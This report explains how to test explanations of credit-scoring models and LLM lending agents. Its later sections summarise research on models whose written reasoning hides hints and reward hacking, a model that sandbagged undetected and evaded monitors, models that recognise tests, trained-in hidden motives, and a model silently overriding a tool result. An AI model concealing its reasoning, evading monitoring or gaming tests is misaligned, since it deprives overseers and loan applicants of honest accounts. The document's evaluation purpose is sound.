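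But the simplified formula is exactly right for nine applicants in ten and 20 points too high for the other one in ten. Someone with an income of 65,000 euros, one missed payment and two years at her address scores 605, so the model refuses her. The simplified formula gives her 625, a passing score. It wrongly passes everyone with the joint deduction whose true score is between 600 and 619.

The tester should therefore also report the largest error and the share of applicants for whom the explanation predicts the wrong decision, overall and by group. Some important groups are defined by combinations of inputs that nobody thought to check. The tester can find them by training a shallow decision tree to predict where the explanation is wrong.

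Some testers check only that the Shapley contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, which is always true if the software works. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a paper on reasons for refusing credit, points out that an exact sum doesn't show that the lender chose a suitable applicant for the comparison. It also doesn't show which fact to give as the reason for refusal. If the model treats several facts about credit cards as one block, a large contribution from the block could come from a high balance or a low credit limit.

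An explanation can also predict the right scores for the wrong reasons, for example by using age as a stand-in for years at an address. A measure called infidelity addresses this. The tester alters the applicant's inputs at random, compares the score change the explanation predicts with the actual change, and averages the squared differences. If the tester removes our applicant's missed payment, the simplified formula predicts a gain of 40 points but the model's score rises by 60, a squared difference of 400. If the tester adds 1,000 euros of income, the predicted and actual gains are both 2 points, so the difference is zero. The result therefore depends on which changes the tester tries, and someone who mostly varied income would find the formula nearly perfect.

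### Deletion tests

A deletion test, which researchers call comprehensiveness, checks whether an input named in an explanation affected the model's score. The tester replaces that input with the baseline applicant's value and reruns the model. If the input mattered, the score should change a lot. In a related test, sufficiency, the tester keeps the named input, replaces all the others, and checks whether the score stays close to the original.

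For our applicant, who scored 545, the missed payment ranks first in both tests, but the second reason differs. The baseline is an applicant who earns 40,000 euros, has no missed payments, has lived at the same address for three years, and scores 620.

| Possible second reason | Her score with the baseline's value for this input | The baseline's score with her value for this input |
|---|---|---|
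| Two years at the address | 570, up 25 | 615, down 5 |
| Income of 35,000 euros | 555, up 10 | 610, down 10 |

The address matters more than income in the deletion test (middle column) but less in the sufficiency test (right-hand column), because a short stay doesn't trigger the joint deduction without a missed payment.

This is a general problem. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any one of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two tests. They argue that the test should depend on the explanation's claim and purpose. The lender's notice gives the score the applicant would have had without each problem. That is a claim about deletion, so deletion is the right test. The lender should choose the test before seeing any results.

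Deletion tests can create unrealistic applicants, such as someone with no credit history and six missed payments. The model never learned from such cases, so its scores for them may mean very little. Taking replacement values from similar real applicants reduces the problem. The developers could also retrain the model without the named input, but then they would be testing a different model.

### Stability

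Two applicants whose incomes differ by 50 euros should normally get the same reasons. To check this, a tester changes an input slightly, generates the explanation again, and sees whether the main reasons and their order stay the same.

The tester first has to find out how much the explanation varies when the method is run repeatedly on the same application and model. Two of the most common methods are SHAP, which calculates or estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of an application and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for them. LIME and some versions of SHAP use random samples, so they can give different results for the same application.

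Technical choices that hardly affect decisions can also change the reasons given for them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that grouping a number into bands, instead of using its exact value, changed the predicted class in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases but materially changed the SHAP explanation in a large majority of cases. The reasons an applicant receives could therefore depend on whether a developer stored her age as an exact number or a band.

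A stable explanation can still be false. A letter that gives everyone the reason "insufficient income" is perfectly stable, even when an applicant's income is sufficient. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), LIME was the most stable method on German Credit, a widely used dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, but only six of its ten most important inputs were also in SHAP's top ten. Some explanations should also change suddenly. When someone with a missed payment reaches three years at her address, the joint deduction disappears, and the reasons she is given should change too. A stability test should therefore count only cases in which the score barely changes.

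### Scrambled models

An explanation method may describe what credit models usually do instead of what this one does. To check, the tester copies the model and either randomizes the copy's weights or retrains it on data with shuffled outcomes. The tester then uses the method to explain the copy's decisions about the same applicants. If the method still gives missed payments as the reason for most refusals, its reasons don't come from the model. A language model that writes plausible refusal letters without using the log would fail this test.

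In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced checks for image recognition that compare a method's results for a trained network with its results for a scrambled one. Some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture gave much the same result for both. The checks are easy to pass, because a method can respond to every change in the model and still describe the model wrongly.

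### How often methods disagree

A lender that uses several methods to explain the same decision will often get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy appear as a reason to refuse a loan in one explanation and as a reason to approve it in another.

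The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for multiple people. Disagreement was stronger on the German Credit data, possibly because it has more inputs. When data scientists had to choose between conflicting explanations, in 86% of their answers they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

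*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports similar results for a credit-risk model. SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their 10 most important inputs but ordered them differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (1 would be the same order). LIME's most important input, owning a home, came eleventh in SHAP's list. The order matters a great deal for a letter with room for only two or three reasons.

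The most realistic test of commercial tools had somewhat better results. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) had seven companies explain the same credit models, built on real US credit records, and compared their tools with open-source ones. No tool was best at every task, but according to FinRegLab (2023), the non-profit that ran the project with them, some tools could reliably identify the features that matter for regulatory purposes, even in complex models. A lender should therefore test the tool it plans to use on its own model.

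Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may use different baselines. The lender should choose its method in advance, as it does its baseline, so that it can't pick whichever answer suits it.

### Deliberate manipulation

Researchers have built models that base their decisions on gender or race while SHAP or LIME identifies a harmless input as the main reason. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that such models can make both methods give misleading explanations with very little loss of accuracy.

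In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) checked whether tests of explanations would detect the manipulation. They reproduced it in ten cases, using the German Credit dataset and two criminal justice datasets. In each case they compared true explanations, which named gender or race, with false ones.

| Test | Cases in which it failed to prefer the true explanation |
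|---|---|
| Alter the inputs that the explanation calls important | 3 of 10 |
| Alter the inputs that it calls unimportant | 7 of 10 |
| AXE, which uses only real applicants | 0 of 10 |

Altering inputs produces artificial applications, and a manipulated model can treat these differently from real ones. AXE instead finds the real applicants who are most similar to the applicant in question on the inputs ranked most important in the explanation. It then checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about that applicant.

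Ten cases is a small sample, and the researchers who ran the comparison also invented AXE. An input can also predict a decision without causing it. The lender's model doesn't use age, but it refuses reliable borrowers more often when they are under 26, so an explanation that wrongly names age might score well on AXE. Still, these results are a strong reason for auditors to examine real decisions and the model itself, and never to accept explanations as proof that a model is fair.

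### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

An explanation that passes all these tests may still be useless to its reader, and researchers seldom check. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of the 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the explainable AI papers, included a test with people. Another 109 had no such test, and 16 were off topic.

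The true share is probably higher, because the search missed papers that tested explanations with people but didn't say so in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested explanations with users. They argue that even if they had undercounted tenfold, the share would be only 7%.

The 128 studies also vary in quality. Thirteen don't report how many people took part, and many used students instead of the pilots, doctors or other experts who would use the system. Some simply asked participants whether they found the system explainable.

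### Whether explanations improve decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the best recent meta-analysis and combines 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study measured how often people chose correctly in a classification task. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
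| AI advice with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice, and explanations add very little. If the accuracy of loan officers has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would raise accuracy by less than one point. Even that may be an overestimate, since the better studies found no significant effect. The type of explanation made no significant difference either. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. None of the studies measured whether an applicant can use a counterfactual to plan her next application.

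Explanations may help under some conditions even if they don't help on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the better of the two working alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on whether their decisions were right, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. With both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, though the interval includes zero. Only 10 of the studies gave any feedback, and none varied it within an experiment, so something else may explain the difference. A lender could still try giving loan officers both, but they would have to practise on old loans with known outcomes, because feedback on new loans takes years and never arrives for refused applicants.

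The wording of an explanation can also do harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations that researchers had adjusted to be high or low in persuasiveness. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, a set of experiments on choosing job candidates, found that explanations didn't make up for the harm from wrong advice.

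*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used records of human decisions to train a language model to write explanations that help people recognise AI-written text. People who read these explanations were right 63.8% of the time, and only these explanations raised accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%. The results are also a reason not to replace human test participants with a language model. With explanations written before the training, a language model acting as a participant was right 76.4% of the time, while real people did little better than chance.

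### Designing a user study

Before recruiting anyone, the lender should check whether the explanation tells the reader anything new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-examined an experiment in which explanations had barely improved people's judgements about the tone of a text. That result was unsurprising because the explanations added little to what people could see for themselves. Similarly, a loan officer with the applicant's file open may learn little from an explanation that lists what is in it.

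The test should use the people who will rely on the explanation, doing the task they will use it for. To test the loan officers' screen, the lender can give officers a set of files and ask them to accept or override each score. Some files should contain a planted error that makes the score wrong, such as a payslip that shows twice the income the model used. The lender randomly assigns officers to see either the score alone or the score with its explanation, and gives everyone the same files and time limit. Without the score-only group, the lender can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the score.

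To test the letter, the lender needs people who apply for loans, including some who find official letters difficult. The lender can ask them to name the main reason for the refusal, point out a wrong entry, and predict whether a second application would succeed, much as Dodge and colleagues had people predict an AI's next move. A comparison group gets a letter without reasons. Because the lender shouldn't withhold reasons from real applicants, it has to use volunteers and invented cases.

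Like satisfaction, trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites research in which users trusted the interface that led to worse results. Researchers still often measure trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured it, 23 that measured performance, and only 2 that measured reliance on the system.

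Total accuracy can mislead as well. Suppose the score is right in 80% of the test files, and the study produces these results:

| | Score alone | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right scores that officers accept | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong scores that officers override | 20% | 10% |
| All decisions that are correct | 76% | 78% |

The explanation makes officers agree with the model more often, whether it is right or wrong. As a result, they make more correct decisions overall but catch only half as many of the model's errors. The lender should report the first two rows separately, because catching errors is the main reason to have a loan officer.

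### How many people a study needs

Suppose officers make 70% of decisions correctly without an explanation, and the lender wants to be able to detect a rise to 75%. The usual standards are a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of people per group:

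(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The study needs about 1,250 people in each group if each person makes one decision. If each makes 20, it needs about 180 per group, assuming a modest correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same person. Because of that correlation, the number of people needed doesn't fall by a factor of 20. To detect a rise from 70% to 80%, the lender would need about 290 people per group with one decision each, or just over 40 with 20 decisions each.

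Many lenders can therefore detect only large improvements. Detecting an effect as small as the average Haag found would take more than 1,900 people per group. If a study with 15 officers in each group finds "no significant difference", the lender learns almost nothing. It could ask the vendor to run one large study across several customers.

Testing the letter takes fewer people if the lender only wants to know whether most readers understand it. Ten readers are enough to show that a letter is bad, but too few to confirm that it works. If eight of ten name the main reason, the true share of readers who can do so could be from 44% to 97%. If 40 of 50 name it, the range narrows to between 66% and 90%.

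### A test plan

The lender should run these tests in order and fix each failure before starting the next test. The thresholds are suggestions for the credit model, and the lender should set its own before seeing any results. The first six tests need no participants, so the lender can run them on thousands of applications. The large sample matters because 50 letters without a mistake are still compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

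| Test | Pass threshold | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repetition: explain 1,000 unchanged applications 20 times each | The same top two reasons every time for 99% of applications | The method uses too few random samples. Use more, or calculate exactly. |
| 2. Fidelity: predict the past year's decisions from the explanations | At most 0.5% wrong overall and 1% in any group of 200 or more | The explanation omits something, often a combination of inputs. Add it, or remove it from the model. |
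| 3. Deletion: replace inputs with values from similar applicants who passed | The main reason moves the score more than any unnamed input in 95% of refusals | The letter names the wrong reason, or should name a combination. |
| 4. Stability: change each number by 1% and keep the cases where the score moves by less than 2 points | The same top two reasons in 95% of cases | The method is unstable, or two reasons are almost equally important and the letter should say so. |
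| 5. Scrambling: explain the same applicants with 20 scrambled copies of the model | The main reason changes for at least half of them, on average | The reasons don't depend on the model. Use another method. |
| 6. Real decisions: compare approval rates by gender and age among applicants with similar stated reasons | No gap above 2 percentage points | Something the explanations don't show affects decisions. An auditor has to examine the model itself. |
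| 7. Applicants: 50 people read the letter and 50 read one without reasons | At least 40 name the main reason, and at least 10 more than in the other group | The letter is accurate but unclear. Rewrite it and test it on new people. |
| 8. Loan officers: compare decisions with and without the explanation | Officers override at least 10 percentage points more wrong scores, a significant difference, and accept at most 2 points fewer right ones | If they override fewer wrong scores, the explanation encourages blind agreement, so take it off the screen. If nothing changes, either it doesn't help or the study was too small. |

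## Language models and agents

The lender's credit model turns three inputs into one score. Suppose the lender instead uses an agent for self-employed applicants, which is a language model that can operate software tools. The agent reads the applicant's letter, her accounts and two years of bank statements, requests her record from the credit agency, works out her income, and writes a recommendation that the lender follows automatically. This may take thirty steps, and nobody has specified which facts count or by how much.

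### Why the earlier methods fit poorly

A missed payment means the same thing in every application, so a tester can remove it and see how the score changes. But the agent's input might be 15,000 words of text, where removing one word usually changes nothing or leaves a nonsensical sentence. Removing whole sentences works better, but the same fact may appear elsewhere. If the letter mentions that the applicant lost her biggest client and the accounts show it too, deleting only one of them leaves the recommendation unchanged. The tester could delete both, as LG Bayreuth required for similar items, but would first have to notice that they report the same fact. The tester also has no clear baseline, because nobody can define a neutral letter the way one can define an applicant with no missed payments.

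The output is a bigger problem, because Shapley values divide up a number, whereas the agent produces a text and a chain of actions. A tester could use the probability of the word "refuse" as the number, but that would leave out how the agent reached its recommendation. Suppose that at step 4 the agent mistakes a 12,000-euro transfer to the applicant's own savings account for a business expense. Her average income over the two years is then calculated as 29,000 euros instead of 35,000, and every later step uses the wrong figure. An attribution for the final recommendation would correctly identify low income as the main factor, but it would not show the mistake at step 4.

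Language models usually generate text partly at random. An agent may therefore request different documents or take the steps in another order on a second run with the same file, so a tester has to run each version of the input many times before attributing a difference to the change.

### The model's stated reasoning

Most current language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates each word from all the words before it, so this reasoning can influence the answer. But the model also has the original input, and the answer doesn't have to depend on the written reasoning.

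*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for a model's reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose an agent reviewing an application writes that the applicant's income is too irregular and recommends refusal. The reasoning is sufficient if it largely determines the recommendation. It is complete if it captures everything in the file that affected the recommendation, so it would be incomplete if the applicant's surname also had an effect. It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the recommendation.

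Researchers test whether a model needs its written reasoning by interfering with it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the standard methods: ask for the answer without reasoning, insert a mistake, reword the text, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model didn't need the reasoning. If it stays the same after an inserted mistake, the evidence is weaker, because the model may have corrected the mistake later.

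### What the hint experiments found

Completeness is harder to test because the tester has to know about an influence that the reasoning might leave out, so testers usually plant one. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added hints about the answer to exam questions, some correct and some deliberately wrong. When a model used a hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

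Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the rates were lower on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones, by a relative 44% for Claude and 32% for R1. Training the models to use their reasoning more effectively helped only a little. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that the rates levelled off at 28% on the easier questions and 20% on the harder ones. In another part of the study, models learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored, and their reasoning disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases.

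*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest test since then, covers 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs that contained one. In these cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint as rarely as 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and as often as 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

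How often the reasoning mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. It mentioned hints that appealed to someone's opinion in only 53.9% of cases, which should worry a lender whose files contain brokers' recommendations. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

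In a keyword search, Young also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an applicant who sees only the answer would miss most of these influences. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a contract that sets a pass mark has to specify who or what decides whether the reasoning mentioned an influence.

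### How much the hint results matter for a loan

The best objection to the hint experiments, made in a reader's reply to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, is that a model can copy a hinted answer with almost no reasoning, so it has no need to write anything about it, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down the steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites supporting work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites a finding that models often continue to write reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

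The lower rates on hard questions don't necessarily contradict this, since a hint lets the model skip the hard part. For the lender, the stated reasoning is probably more trustworthy for the income calculation than for the recommendation. A surname or district could sway the recommendation without appearing in any written step, so the stated reasoning is least reliable for ruling out discrimination, which is what the applicant most needs it for.

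The lender can test directly whether surnames affect the agent's recommendations. It could take 500 old files, change only the surname, and run each version 20 times to separate the effect of the name from random variation. If the recommendations change with the surname, the agent has failed, whether or not its reasoning mentions the name. This test is more useful than planting hints in exam questions, because some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4, follow those hints too rarely to provide many cases.

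Stated reasoning can help someone catch misbehaviour even when it is incomplete. Researchers call this monitorability, and it has been getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. These findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning. According to the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths. A lender that relies on reading the agent's reasoning should repeat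 its tests before moving to a newer model.

### Readings of internal activity

A language model turns input text into output text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks each activation into features, such as "arithmetic" or "Russian". The volume of data makes this work difficult. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax.

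The researchers tried averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation. This lost some detail. When another model had to pick the right turn from ten using only the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. But when it judged which set better described the whole turn, it preferred the averaged features in 77% of comparisons.

A newer tool translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and has to reconstruct the activation. The score for this is:

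1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score is a kind of fidelity test, but it applies to the description as a whole, so a description can score well and still contain false sentences. Rewording the descriptions and translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which is some evidence that the descriptions work through their ordinary meaning and not through a private code.

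The researchers edited the descriptions to check whether they reflect something that affects the output. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the difference back into an activation, and added that to the model's own activation. Odd answers became much more common. A similar edit to a poem changed the planned rhyme only about half the time.

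The tool can also find things that the written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised it was being tested in 16% of runs of a safety test on destructive coding and on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In the safety test, Claude never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, a lender's results from invented files may not carry over to real ones, so it is safer to test with real old files.

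In another experiment, an automated auditor had to uncover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The tool clearly helped, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts when using it.

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has just read, such as quotations that aren't there. A reader can catch these errors by checking the text, but can't check claims about the model's thinking in the same way. General themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur over several words. The compute required is another obstacle, because the tool writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. The lender also needs access to the activations, which it doesn't have if it rents a closed model over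 the internet.

### Why Anthropic changed its research priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. On 3 December 2026, it announced that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing its causes (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason for the change was that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another was the need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems.

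Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An auditor should take this seriously, since it comes from the people who build the tools and have the best access to the models.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had already turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems. The interpretability company Goodfire is not moving in this direction, and argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In one of its results, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but points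 out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether it applies to those labs' models, because their designs are secret. Even if it does, identifying what a neuron responds to is far from enough to tell an applicant why they were refused.

### Records of actions and sources

An agent acts by sending requests to other software, and that software can record every request and reply. The record doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. It should contain the model version, the instructions, every document as the agent received it, every tool call with its result, and any human approval. It should also identify the source document and line for each fact in the recommendation.

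The case of the misread transfer shows a gap in such records. If the agent classifies the transfer silently, the log shows only that it opened the bank statement and later reported an income of 29,000 euros. The lender should therefore make the agent write its intermediate results to a worksheet:

| Step | Action | What the record keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opens the bank statements | Copies of the files, with checksums |
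| 4 | Classifies a 12,000-euro transfer as an expense | Worksheet row, with statement page and line |
| 7 | Calculates average income | Formula, inputs and result: 29,000 euros |
| 11 | Requests the credit record | Request, reply and time |
| 30 | Recommends refusal | Full text, with the source of each fact |

A loan officer can now find the mistake at step 4 in a few minutes. The record still doesn't show why the agent made it, or how much the income figure contributed to the refusal.

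The lender can test such a record by comparing it with logs the agent can't alter, such as the credit agency's own list of requests. It can also check whether a sample of cited lines exist and support the statements they're attached to, since a citation can look right and be wrong. When Nelson Liu and colleagues checked four AI search engines in 2023, only about three quarters of the citations supported their sentences. Those products are long out of date, so the lender needs to measure how often its own agent's citations hold up. The lender can also rerun the agent many times with one document corrected or removed to see whether the recommendation depends on that document.

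A fourth test is to plant a wrong result in a tool and see what the agent reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6, rigging a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. A record of the tool call is enough to show the discrepancy, but finding a likely cause required readings of the model's internal activity. These suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the tool. The researchers confirmed this with a second interpretability method.

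Developers also use records to monitor agents while they work. OpenAI monitors every run in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools for an outside customer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If those flags depend partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could come from reasoning that reveals less rather than from better behaviour. A lender should therefore give more weight to flags based on actions.

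### What developers of general-purpose models must disclose

The lender probably builds its agent on another company's model, so it depends on what that company discloses. Article 53 of the AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, although models released before then have until August 2027. It requires four things:

- technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request, covering the model's design, training, testing and energy use
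- information for companies that build the model into their own systems, so that they understand its capabilities and limits
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a standard form that specifies which items go to the AI Office, to national authorities or to companies like our lender. For models with systemic risk, the code also requires a safety framework and a report on each model, but most of this goes to the AI Office. The training summary is the only document that providers must make public.

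California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the role of any outside evaluators. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish but must give their reasons.

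Another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since the same date. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to authorities during inspections. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, is due to take effect in January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to explain individual outputs or to make such explanations possible.

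### How fully they disclose it

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 items of information about their main model, its training and its use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Part of the drop may come from changes to the items and the list of companies, so it doesn't prove that every company became more secretive.

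IBM scored 95, so trade secrets evidently don't prevent a high score. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. They share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, scored in the middle. According to the index, this is because large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

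Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, earning around five times as many points on questions about how they build their models, including data and computing power. Business customers may be better placed to insist on answers, which would be encouraging for a lender with a large contract.

The index's scores predate SB 53 and the EU's power to impose fines, and they cover models that have since been replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, only seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, and the index's team prepared the other six. A high score means only that a company disclosed a lot, so a lender can't use it to judge whether the reasons the agent gives are true.

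### Which requirements the agent can meet

| Requirement | Can the agent meet it today? |
|---|---|
| Tell applicants that an AI system is involved | Yes, with a notice |
| Reconstruct what the agent did, and with which version and documents | Yes, if software outside the model keeps the record |
| Show the source of each stated fact | Yes, if someone checks a sample of the citations |
| Describe the underlying model's training and limits | Partly, depending on its developer |
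| Show that a surname or district doesn't affect recommendations | Across many files, by testing, but not for one applicant |
| Answer "why did you just do that?" (IEEE 7001, user level 3) | Only in form, because nobody can confirm that the answer is honest |
| Log the reasons for decisions (IEEE 7001, investigator level 4) | Only in form, if the log contains just the stated reasoning |
| Explain the main elements of a refusal (AI Act, Article 86) or the procedure "actually applied" (GDPR, Article 15) | Only in form, if the model weighed the facts itself |

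The last row is the most serious for the lender because it covers legal duties to the applicant. The agent could produce a fluent, specific letter for every refusal, and the lender would have no reliable way to tell which letters are true.

The lender can avoid most of this problem by not letting the language model make the decision. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method in which a language model translates a question into code that produces the answer. Our lender could have the agent extract the applicant's income, missed payments and years at her address, and then put these into the scoring formula. The misread transfer would lower her income by 6,000 euros and therefore her score by exactly 12 points. The notice would show the income figure, so she could point out the mistake.

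A loan officer can check the agent's figure against the bank statement, even though nobody can fully explain why the agent misread it. She can't check open-ended judgements, such as whether a business plan is realistic, in the same way, because no formula covers them. For those, the lender should have the agent collect the evidence with its sources and leave the decision to a loan officer, who can give her own reasons and change her mind.

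## Keeping explanations and documents true when the system changes

A few months after the refusal, our applicant gets the credit agency to delete the missed payment, which was a mistake, and finds a job that pays 42,500 euros a year. The lender's notice told her that it would have approved her on these terms, and under the formula it used then she would score exactly 620. But the lender has since retrained its model. Each additional 1,000 euros of income now adds 1 point instead of 2, and everything else is the same. Her score is therefore:

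600 + 1 × (42.5 − 30) − 5 = 607.5

The lender refuses her again. She would now need an income of 55,000 euros, or another two and a half years at her address.

The notice still correctly explains why the lender first refused her, because its reasons describe what version 4.2 of the model did. Its advice is out of date, as are several other things the lender relies on. The baseline applicant, who earned 40,000 euros and narrowly passed, now scores 610, so the lender would be explaining refusals by comparison with someone it would also refuse. The error rates by age in the instructions for use also describe the old version.

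### Five ways a system can change

| Change | Example | What stops being valid |
|---|---|---|
| Continued learning in use | The model adjusts its weights after every repayment | Advice and recalculated scores, possibly within hours; every test result, since the tested version no longer exists |
| Scheduled retraining | Version 4.3 replaces version 4.2 | Advice, the baseline, error rates by group, results of fidelity and deletion tests |
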